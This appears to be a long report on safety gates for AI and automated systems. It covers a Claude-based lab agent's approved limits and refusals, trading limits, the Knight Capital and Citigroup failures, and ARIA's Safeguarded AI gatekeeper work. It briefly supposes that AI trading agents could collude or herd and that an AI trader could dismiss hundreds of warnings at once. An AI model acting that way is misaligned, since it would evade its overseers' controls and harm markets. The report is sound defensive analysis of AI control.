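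In Liu and colleagues' laboratory at the University of Toronto, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose which samples to measure and interpreted the results. People made most of the other decisions. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared all 28 reactions. A researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells, and then separately switched on the agent's ability to act. The agent needed no further approval within those limits. Its longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 samples.

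The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Count |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Nobody had switched on the agent yet | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

None of these refusals concerned a chemical hazard. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical" and suggest adding a hazard assessment before people approve a campaign. Operational checks were probably enough for reactions this small, with a fixed measuring method.

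About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record without passing through the approval step. The change was harmless and the agent did not make it, but a limit that anyone can edit outside the gate breaks the no-bypass rule. The software checks the campaign's limits in the agent's own process, while a separate service on the instrument's computer checks things like the approved methods and the queue. Moving the injection limit to that service would make it more independent of the agent. The emergency stop was never tested during the campaign, so the evidence for the backup action is weaker than for the ordinary checks.

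Other laboratories require a person at different points. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a campaign can't start until a technician has finished setting up the robot, and if the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system must wait for a person. Restarting the server doesn't reset the fault count, so the agent can't use a restart to keep retrying. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, AutoLabs turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, a language model checks the instructions against a list of criteria, and a person reviews them before the robot runs. The model's check is not independent if the same kind of model wrote the instructions, so the person's review is the effective gate.

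People can't practically review every experiment at a larger scale. In Ginkgo's work with OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote recipes for producing a protein, and the laboratory ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or about one every nine minutes. The companies reported a 40% cost reduction, but no outside scientists had reviewed their paper. Ginkgo's founders told Yellowstone Public Radio that people still need to supply the right questions and constraints. At this pace, people can only approve the limits the AI works within, so the quality of the gates that enforce those limits matters much more.

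The limits also affect how well the AI works. Liu and colleagues replayed their data to the agent with different injection limits. Under a tight limit, the agent typically found the best reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. When it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it tested them in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the second case only once, but it suggests that a strict limit need not make the agent less useful.

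### The six questions, layer by layer

| Question | Motion | Instruments | Chemistry, with a quantity limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do instruments measure the state? | The arm, yes; people only if sensors work | Mostly, but not always whether a vial is present | The amount, yes; the product's identity, not always | No |
| Does the model predict the next state? | Yes | Yes, when a command causes the change | It only has to bound the energy | No |
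| Does a known bound hold on the disturbance? | A person's speed, or a wall | Not on drops and blockages | Energy per gram, if air is excluded | No |
| Does a backup action always exist? | Stopping | Usually doing nothing, once the arm has set down its load | Adding nothing, inside a container that can hold the worst case | Keeping the product locked up |
| Does the safe set capture the harm? | Yes, for collisions | Mostly, for breakage and spills | For heat and pressure, but not for poisons | Only for listed substances |
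| Does anything detect a departure? | A distance sensor | Comparing the expected and actual states | Temperature and pressure, perhaps too late to act | Usually nothing until someone uses the product |

The chemistry column is much better than the one for a new reaction in a full-size reactor because the quantities are smaller. If a laboratory moved from 1 g to 1 kg in the same 10 L vessel, the worst-case energy would rise to 5 MJ, far more than the vessel could contain, and the gate would then need a model of the reaction. A sensible rule would let the AI plan freely below the quantity limit and require a hazard study before anyone raises the limit.

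The layers also affect each other. If an arm drops two vials and their contents mix, they may react in a way that no planner proposed. The container therefore has to withstand the worst combination of materials that a single accident could mix, even if the motion gate is supposed to prevent that accident.

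## Limits on automated trading

A trading firm knows its own orders, positions and cash almost exactly, so a gate on its orders needs no forecast or physical model. The gate can guarantee that the firm never holds more than a set number of shares, but not what those shares will be worth, and it can't predict what other firms are about to do.

### Counting every open order as filled

An order to buy shares may fill at once, in pieces over several hours, or never. Until it fills or the exchange confirms its cancellation, the order is *open*, and a request to cancel may arrive too late. The gate therefore has to treat every open order as if it had already filled. With a limit of L shares in either direction, the invariant is

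position + open buy orders ≤ L

position − open sell orders ≥ −L

A short position, in which the firm has sold borrowed shares, counts as negative. The table tracks an AI trader with a limit of 10,000 shares.

| Event | Position | Open buy orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| AI tries to buy 2,000 more; the gate blocks it | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| AI tries to buy 1,000 more; the gate passes it | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
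| 2,500 shares fill | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| AI asks the exchange to cancel the rest | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 500 more fill before the request arrives | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The exchange confirms the cancellation | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

To prove that the limit holds, we check each kind of event. A new buy order raises the total by its size, and the gate passes it only if the result is within L. A fill moves shares from open orders to shares held, so the total doesn't change. A confirmed cancellation lowers it. If news of a fill arrives late, the gate still counts those shares under open orders, so its total is still right. If news of a cancellation arrives late, the gate's total is too high, which only makes the gate stricter. Sales only lower this total, and the second condition works the same way with the signs reversed. By the same induction as for the water tank, the limit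 holds for any number of orders.

The market can change the firm's position only by filling open orders, and the gate has already allowed for all of them. The backup action is to send no order. A gate that checked only the position would allow 4,000 more shares at the start of the table, on top of the 3,000 already on order, and the firm could end up with 13,000.

The proof assumes that every order passes through one count. If the AI runs on eight servers with a separate gate on each, the gates have to share a running total or split the 10,000-share limit into 1,250 shares each. The proof also assumes that trades are final, but exchanges sometimes cancel them afterwards. If a firm holding 10,000 shares sells 4,000, buys 4,000 back, and the exchange then cancels the sale, the firm holds 14,000 shares even though none of its orders broke the rule. A safer gate would keep counting sold shares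 toward the limit until the exchange's deadline for cancelling the sale had passed.

### What the rules require

US law has required gates on orders for more than a decade, under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, which are set for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range.

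A check on price is often called a *price collar*. A 5% collar blocks any order to buy at more than 5% above a reference price, so a purchase of 10,000 shares at around $50 can overpay by at most $25,000. If the reference is the latest price, the collar moves with the market, and a program that keeps buying can push the price up by 5% ten times, or 63% in all. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggests measuring a series of small orders against the price at the start of the series.

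SEC Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to keep their financial controls under their "direct and exclusive control", which is close to the no-bypass rule for a verifier. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. But the controls only have to be "reasonably designed", and each firm picks its own thresholds. FINRA still finds firms that set unreasonable thresholds, exempt some types of order, or fail to consider their separate controls together. In June 2026 the SEC proposed a large rollback of other trading rules, which would make conforming changes to Rule 15c3-5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

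The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) similarly requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before they reach the market, including with price collars and caps on the size of orders and the number of messages. A firm must also have a *kill switch* that can immediately cancel all its open orders on every exchange. The switch does not change the positions the firm already holds. If the firm in the table had used one when 2,500 shares had filled, it would still own at least 8,500 shares and would gain or lose money as their price changed.

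### What a position limit leaves open

Suppose a firm holds 10,000 shares at $50, the most its limits allow. Bad news comes out overnight and the stock opens at $35. The firm has lost $150,000 without breaching any limit.

Many traders use a *stop-loss order*, which sells the shares once the price falls to a chosen level. The sale takes place at whatever price buyers offer, so a stop at $48 caps the loss at $20,000 only if someone will buy at $48. If nobody trades between $50 and $35, the order triggers at $35 and the firm still loses $150,000. A stop-loss with a minimum price of $47 would not sell at all, and the firm would keep the shares while they fell further. Price bands, such as the temporary ones the SEC approved in August 2026 for overnight trading, block trades too far from recent prices. They can delay a fall, but they don't supply a buyer at $48.

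If the firm has not borrowed money, its loss on this position can't exceed $500,000, because a share's price can't fall below zero. The loss on a short position has no maximum. A firm that sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $50 loses $1 million if the price reaches $150, and $4.5 million if it reaches $500, while its position stays at 10,000 shares.

A position limit also doesn't limit repeated small losses. Suppose buyers pay $50.10 for a share and sellers receive $50.00. An AI that buys 10,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $1,000. If it does this once a second for a trading day of six and a half hours, it loses $23.4 million without ever holding more than 10,000 shares.

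A better gate adds an invariant on the money:

cash − cost of open buy orders ≥ 0

shares held − open sell orders ≥ 0

The proof is the same as for the position limit. The first condition rules out borrowing and the second rules out short selling, so an account that starts with $500,000 can't lose more than $500,000, however the AI trades or prices move. The gate has to calculate the most an order could cost, including fees, so every buy order needs a maximum price. A firm that can afford to lose $100,000 can give the AI an account with $100,000 in it. This is the strongest guarantee available in trading, but most professional firms would find it too restrictive because they routinely borrow and sell short.

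### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program called SMARS, made unintended trades for 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order (the parent) into smaller child orders. An old function in the program, unused since 2003, had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, and a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that flag reached the eighth server, where the flag still switched on the old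 function, and the server kept sending child orders after the parents were complete. These orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short.

Most of Knight's checks ran before orders reached its router, SMARS, when the orders were still correct. Knight did not compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Its 9.5% price collar did not apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Limits on some trading groups did not count open orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. A monitoring screen showed the positions but raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them.

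Two different invariants would have worked here. The first applies the position rule to each parent order, so that shares already traded plus those in open child orders never exceed the parent's size. The counter that Knight moved in 2005 did roughly this. A gate enforcing this rule at the router's exit would have stopped the first excess order.

The second rule is a limit for the whole firm. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses had stayed in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. Such a limit is hard to set for a firm of Knight's size because it has to leave room for ordinary business. The rule about parent orders doesn't have this problem, since no legitimate order needs to break it.

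Knight's staff also had no procedure for disconnecting the router. While searching for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers as on the eighth. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails about an error that included the old function's name, but the emails were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

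The router contained no AI, but an AI agent could fail the same way. If an agent never received confirmation that its order had filled, it might reasonably send the order again. Both invariants would stop it.

### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. This created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the basket.

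The screen should have shown the mistake, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 in one field and displayed the basket's value as −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these at once. Hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override, removed $248 billion of the orders. The remaining $196 billion went to a program that sells gradually over the day. Controls in that program blocked or suspended most of the orders, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after the start. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. Citigroup lost $48 million, and its two UK regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

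| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Hard limit on the whole basket | Missing in London, although the New York desk had had one since 2013 |
| Warning about the basket's value | Could be overridden, and showed no value because data were missing |
| Hard limit on each order | Set at $2 billion, too high to be effective |
| Suspension when a price moves | Loosened from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and not reviewed afterwards |

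The hard limit on each order held, and no order above $2 billion went through. But a gate that checked only single orders could still pass 349 orders of $2 billion each, a $698 billion basket that would be larger than this one. The position rule would have blocked this basket. It counts open orders as filled, so the whole $444 billion would have counted against the desk's limit before the first share was sold.

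How much the rule would have helped depends on the limit. The New York desk had a hard block at $4 billion, and Citigroup introduced the same limit in London afterwards. That limit would have stopped this basket, which was 111 times that size. It would also let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, which is 67 times what the trader wanted to sell and almost three times what Citigroup sold that morning. The gate can check a basket against the limit exactly, but choosing the limit requires judging how large an error the firm and the market can absorb.

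A gate also needs a rule for missing data. The soft block on the basket's total fired, but its message only stated that the value could not be found. A gate that can't compute the total should block the order, because the total could be as large as the $444 billion in this case. FINRA recommends using a substitute source, such as the previous day's closing price, which would have been enough to catch this error.

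The *Final Notice* (2024) from Citigroup's second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, adds that the firm tested each trading system separately and never tested how an order flowed through all of them. The regulator had also warned Citigroup repeatedly about its trading controls from 2018 onwards. An AI trader would make soft blocks even weaker, because it can dismiss 711 warnings in an instant and probably will if it has learned that most warnings are harmless.

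### When every firm keeps its limits

On 6 May 2010 US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, an event known as the *flash crash*. US regulators traced part of the cause to one large seller, which used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

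A position limit on each firm would have changed little. The seller was hedging shares it already owned, so every sale lowered its risk. The fast traders held few contracts at any moment because they resold them within seconds. A gate on the seller would have needed a different check, such as a minimum price or a cap on how fast it could sell.

Limits can even cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose that each of 50 firms has $100 million of its own money (its capital), owns $400 million of the same shares, and may not hold shares worth more than four times its capital. Prices then fall by 2%. Each firm's shares are now worth $392 million and its capital is $92 million, so it has to sell $24 million of shares to meet its new limit of $368 million. Together the firms sell $1.2 billion. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%, prices drop another 1.2%, the limits fall again,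 and the firms sell more. The sales shrink with each round, and prices settle about 4.5% below where they started.

With 100 such firms, the first round of sales lowers prices by 2.4%, more than the original fall. Prices end up about 16% lower, and each firm loses more than half its capital. Every firm follows its rule after each fall. A firm can't determine from its own records whether 50 or 100 others hold the same shares under the same rule, so its gate can't distinguish a small dip from a crash.

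A limit on the ratio of shares to capital differs from a limit on the number of shares because the ratio changes whenever prices do, even if the firm doesn't trade. The firm can restore the ratio only by selling, which causes the damage.

AI could make more firms behave alike, especially if many of them use the same few models. Central banks have become more worried about this within a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was simulating AI risks, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready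 buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Position limits would not prevent collusion, because agents could keep prices artificially high with very small positions.

In June 2026, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could make a stressed market more volatile, according to the Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is studying this risk with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. Breeden also said that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does, and that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches for the whole market (Seers, 2026).

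A market-wide halt is the nearest thing to a backup action here. An exchange can enforce a halt perfectly on its own market because it processes every trade there. But a halt leaves everyone holding what they held when trading stopped, including people who urgently need to sell, and trading may move elsewhere. Citigroup's sales reached exchanges in 13 countries, so a halt in one of them would have covered only part of the basket. If AI agents had become the main buyers, a kill switch that stopped only them would remove those buyers while prices were falling.

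There is still little public evidence on how AI agents trade in live markets. Breeden said that investors mostly use AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November 2026, traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that agents would not replace them soon, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Traders have an interest in saying this, but it fits Breeden's account. The concern about herding therefore rests on simulations, theory and the behaviour of older trading programs. Breeden thinks the use of agents could rise quickly, and the Bank of England also expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

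### The six questions for a firm and for a market

| Question | A firm's position | A firm's losses | The whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do instruments measure the state? | Yes, from the firm's own records | Partly; the last price may not be the next one | No; nobody sees every firm's positions and rules in time |
| Does the model predict the next state? | Yes, by addition | No, because nobody can predict prices reliably | No |
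| Does a known bound hold on the disturbance? | Yes, only open orders can fill | A price can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit | No |
| Does a backup action always exist? | Sending nothing | Selling, if there are buyers | Halting trade, which also traps sellers |
| Does the safe set capture the harm? | Only the size of the bet | Yes, for the firm's own money | Hard to define, since some sharp falls are justified by news |
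| Does anything detect a departure? | Comparison with the exchange's records | Only after the price has moved | Falling prices, often too late |

The answers in the first column are about the best of any case so far. A firm can check its count against the exchange's record of its trades throughout the day, and any difference means an order has bypassed the gate or someone has recorded a trade wrongly. Knight had the information to do this. One part of its system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but nobody had connected that part to the router.

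The third column has no such remedy, but a firm's gate can limit how much the firm adds to the problem. The simplest way is to cap each order as a share of the stock's usual daily trading. Citigroup now has a hard block at 95%, which stops absurdly large orders but would still allow one nearly as large as a normal day's trading. A 5% cap would allow an order of up to 100,000 shares in a stock that normally trades 2 million a day. The gate would also have to count the day's earlier orders in the same stock, or an AI could send 20 orders of that size and match the stock's usual daily trading.

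## Whether guarantees limited to one domain are the most a gate can give

The gates described so far each cover one kind of harm in one system, such as a train overrunning its limit or a firm placing too large a bet. Some researchers think proofs could constrain AI systems more capable than people wherever those systems act. Critics think a guarantee can cover only as much of the world as our models do, and that our models cover too little. A British funding agency set out in 2024 to gather evidence on the question, but redirected its programme before the main trials began.

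### Proofs at every machine

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the broadest claim, arguing that even a superhuman AI "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. People could therefore let an untrusted AI propose an action with a proof that it meets a specification, and reject any action without a valid proof.

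They want hardware to enforce this. They use *provable contract* to mean secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the action happens. One of their examples is a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, that runs only programs carrying proofs. This puts the gate in the machine instead of the AI, which is an advantage because a gate on one company's AI doesn't check any other company's. A gate inside every DNA synthesis machine would check every order, whoever sent it.

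Tegmark and Omohundro apply the idea to a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicises the attack with bots. They propose a check at each stage. A machine can establish some of what these checks require exactly, but someone would have to predict the rest.

| Proposed check | What a gate could establish | What someone would still have to predict |
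|---|---|---|
| Design software produces only designs proved safe for people | The design itself | What a new organism does to people |
| GPUs run only certified programs | Whether the certificate is valid | Whether its specification excludes every harmful use |
| Chip factories sell only GPUs with this check | Whether each chip has it | What other factories sell |
| DNA synthesis machines require a proof of safety | The sequence, letter by letter | What the sequence does in a living body |
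| Drones need a proof of safety to fly | Position and route | What the drone carries |
| Accounts need proof that a person runs them | Whether the credential is valid | Whether the person posts for a machine |

The middle column is ordinary engineering, comparable to checking a train's position. The right-hand column requires models of biology, other countries' industries and human behaviour.

Imperfect checks would still help, because an attack has to get past several of them. If four checks each missed half of all attempts, and the misses were independent, one attempt in 16 would succeed. But this lowers the risk of each attempt without providing an invariant, so an attacker who can retry would probably succeed within 11 attempts. The attacker can also skip a stage, for instance by using a van instead of a drone.

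### Does the difficulty just move into the model?

Critics of this plan accept that proofs are reliable but say that a proof about the physical world covers only a model of it, so the model could still be wrong. They add that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive what a real system will do. Defenders reply that physicists know the fundamental laws for everyday conditions, that each branch of engineering has well-tested models, and that researchers are already translating some of these into software that checks proofs. Critics answer that nobody can calculate most everyday behaviour from the fundamental laws, so each field uses its own approximations, fits them to data, and adds safety margins to cover what they leave out.

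The explosion at T2 Laboratories supports the critics on this point. The second reaction was consistent with known physical laws, but knowing those laws did not enable the company to predict it.

However, a gate needs only a bound, not a prediction of everything, and the known laws supply some kinds of bound very well. The caps on a server's heat and on the energy in a batch of chemicals, for example, hold even when nobody understands the details. A gate therefore depends on whether a law or a physical barrier caps the quantity that causes the harm, and this varies a great deal. Nothing comparable caps a virus that spreads from person to person, because it copies itself using material in the people it infects.

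The theory of computation shows that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. An older argument concludes that nobody could verify an AI that can run arbitrary programs, but a gate can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof of safety. It will then reject some harmless programs that nobody managed to prove safe, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The gates in this report don't examine the AI's program at all.

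A different part of the argument still holds. An agent that can act anywhere needs a specification that covers everywhere and a model of everything its actions might affect. Restricting where the agent can act would remove this requirement, but replacing the agent with a simpler one would not.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to move from narrow guarantees to wide ones in steps. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, lead author on the framework that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits.

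He planned a proof of concept "in at least one narrow domain", where a gated AI would beat existing operations on performance and robustness. Full deployment there had to be worth billions of pounds. His candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio capacity in mobile networks. A UK government grant notice, also called *Safeguarded AI*, added epidemics, weather prediction, aircraft and spacecraft flight, and robots working among people.

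Dalrymple hoped that work in a narrow domain would help convince governments and developers that they could commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, committing is rational for each of them if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than about 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, and he wanted to change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

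The 5% figure means that Dalrymple's plan never needed a gate on everything. Separate domains would be enough if they were economically valuable and some of them helped defend people against AI systems outside the agreement. The defensive condition is much harder to meet than the economic one.

Dalrymple also named three sceptical claims that the programme would challenge:

- Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world.
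- Even with such a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive.
- Even if developers could train such an AI, nobody would use it.

The work on applications was meant to answer the last of these. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for a first phase and £8.4 million for a second about a year later. By April 2025 nine teams were at work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team, SAGEflex, wanted AI agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance the British grid. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, called the lack of rigorous safeguards the fundamental gap that kept industry from adopting such agents.

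The teams have so far delivered groundwork. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs: a learning method that coordinates many devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their GPUs' power. It doesn't describe either as a certified gate. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry, modelled their processes mathematically and picked out promising uses. Vilkinsons (2026), whose company HASH leads that work, describes in *Safeguarded AI* developing and testing tools with firms, but gives no results from a deployed gate. This is roughly what a first phase should produce, since ARIA funded it to establish requirements and design tests.

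The second phase never happened. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, which would have paid £18 million to a single organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped the second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million, more than the £13.8 million it had planned for both phases of applications.

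Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It starts with cybersecurity and moves to physical systems, such as energy, transport and medical devices, as the tools mature. One design she describes, a gate in this report's sense, combines a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. But she writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

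ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and does not report that a gate failed in any domain. The pivot is therefore not evidence for or against a gate working on a grid or a supply chain. The sceptical claims about competitiveness and adoption remain largely untested, because ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested them in physical systems.

The pivot counts against the plan for wide use. ARIA says it had hoped to show developers a safer way to offer AI than a general chat interface, but that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not be openly available. If anyone can get a dangerous AI without a gate, a gate protects only the customers who choose it. Physical domains also seem slow to work in, since Dalrymple preferred software partly for its much faster feedback loops.

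### Joining guarantees when domains interact

Separate guarantees would be more useful if engineers could combine them. The usual method is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which proves that each system meets its guarantees if the neighbouring systems meet theirs. Each proof uses only the neighbours' guarantees, so nobody needs a detailed model of anyone else's equipment.

Suppose a grid operator can guarantee a frequency between 49.2 and 50.8 Hz as long as a cluster of data centres never changes its load by more than 300 MW at once, and the data centres can guarantee that limit as long as the frequency stays in the band. The two guarantees can depend on each other without circular reasoning if each holds slightly longer than the assumption behind it. If both have held until now, the grid's inertia and reserves keep the frequency in the band for the next second, and the data centres' controls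 keep the load change within 300 MW for that second. The argument then repeats, as in the proof for the water tank.

Joining proofs also saves a great deal of computation. If two systems have three state variables each, and a computer checks 100 values of every variable, it has to check a million states per system, or two million in all. Treating them as one system with six variables would take a trillion. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, applies this style of reasoning to Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists both researchers as funded, and Ammann includes the paper in her reading list.

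The promises also have to be compatible, though, and two that are sound on their own may not be. Suppose that losing 100 MW of load raises the voltage in a region by 1%, and that each 1% rise makes other sites disconnect a further 80 MW. An initial loss of 100 MW then causes another 80, then 64, and so on, totaling 500 MW, which the grid operator can plan for. If the sites disconnect 120 MW for each 1% rise, each round is larger than the one before, and the losses stop only when no load is left to disconnect. The operator knows how load affects voltage and the sites know their own protection settings, but the outcome depends on the product of the two.

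Separate gates can also rely on the same backup. A data centre with a 10 MWh battery might offer the grid 10 MW for half an hour, which takes 5 MWh, while its own cooling gate relies on 8 MWh to keep the pumps running during a power cut. Each proof is correct on its own, but the battery is 3 MWh short if the grid needs help just before the power fails, which is a likely sequence. As with open orders in trading, a single gate should count every promise against the battery as if it had already been called on, and refuse any promise that takes the total above 10 MWh.

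This works where every neighbour has an owner who can make a promise and keep it, as a grid operator, a data centre or a railway can. In the example of the firms with limits on borrowing, each firm needed an assurance that prices wouldn't fall when the others sold, and nobody could give it.

When guarantees are joined, each also depends on the others' assumptions. If 20 domains depend on one another and each has a 1% chance per year of an assumption proving false, the chance that at least one fails in a year is about 18%, assuming the failures are independent. An engineer who joins domains therefore has to make each more reliable than it needed to be alone, or arrange them so that one failure doesn't spread.

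### What AI-written models and proofs could add

Ammann is mainly betting that AI will greatly reduce the work of modelling and proof. Many proofs rely on a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property being proved. A barrier function is one example. Finding a certificate for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is comparatively easy. An AI can search for the certificate and a small trusted program can check it, so a correct checker would reject a false certificate even if the AI were dishonest.

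Better search might remove some of the obstacles in the earlier cases. The proof for ACAS X took hundreds of hours of human work, and the attempt to prepare a certificate method for a 140-bus grid did not finish in practical time. In software, DARPA's HACMS programme has already shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attack by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

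More mathematics would not remove some other obstacles. Proof search can't measure the friction of the rails ahead of a train or ensure that there is a buyer at $48. A model can contain a bound only if somebody has measured it, derived it from a law or enforced it.

AI can also help with measurement, so the lack of data isn't a fixed limit. An AI that runs a robotic laboratory could heat thousands of one-gram samples and look for unexpected reactions, which would have been enough to expose the danger at T2. This works where tests are cheap and harmless, but much less well for financial panics and epidemics, because an experiment realistic enough to be informative would itself be dangerous. People can only study the few that have happened, and the next one may involve different institutions or a different pathogen.

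Models that are easy to produce also create work for reviewers. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models, since everything else depends on them, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof gets easier. If an AI writes a model with 10,000 assumptions and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, one person would need about 21 working weeks to review them all. Proof software can usually list which assumptions a proof used, and if that list has 400 entries, the review takes about 33 hours.

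A reviewer who reads every entry can still fail to notice that one is missing. At T2, the missing entry was the second reaction. Every model depends on the assumption, often unstated, that nothing it leaves out matters. This is the hardest assumption to check because no particular measurement confirms it. Ammann proposes monitoring a running system for observations that don't fit its model.

### Rebuilding a domain to fit its model

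If a domain is too unpredictable for a gate, engineers can sometimes change the domain. Ginkgo's robot arms work behind glass so that nobody has to predict where people will walk. A fence does the same for a vehicle. For example, a driverless vehicle that needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² must be able to stop before the nearest place where a person could step into its path.

| Nearest place a person could appear | Highest speed that allows a stop |
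|---|---|
| 2 m ahead, between parked cars | 14 km/h |
| 5 m ahead, from an open pavement | 24 km/h |
| 100 m ahead, on a fenced track with sensors that reach that far | 120 km/h |

The vehicle, its brakes and its AI are the same in each row. The fence replaces an assumption about how people behave with an assumption about the fence's condition, which an inspector can check.

Software is the extreme case, because people write the whole domain. A programmer can, at least in principle, know every bit of a program and its inputs, while nobody can know a reactor that completely. This is probably part of why cybersecurity appeals to ARIA, along with its urgency. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to write a specification under which nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But that specification would still let in a thief who has stolen a valid password.

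Quantity limits work like fences. The 1 g limit in a robotic laboratory lets the guarantee rest on an assumption about a steel vessel instead of one about unknown chemistry, but it rules out larger batches.

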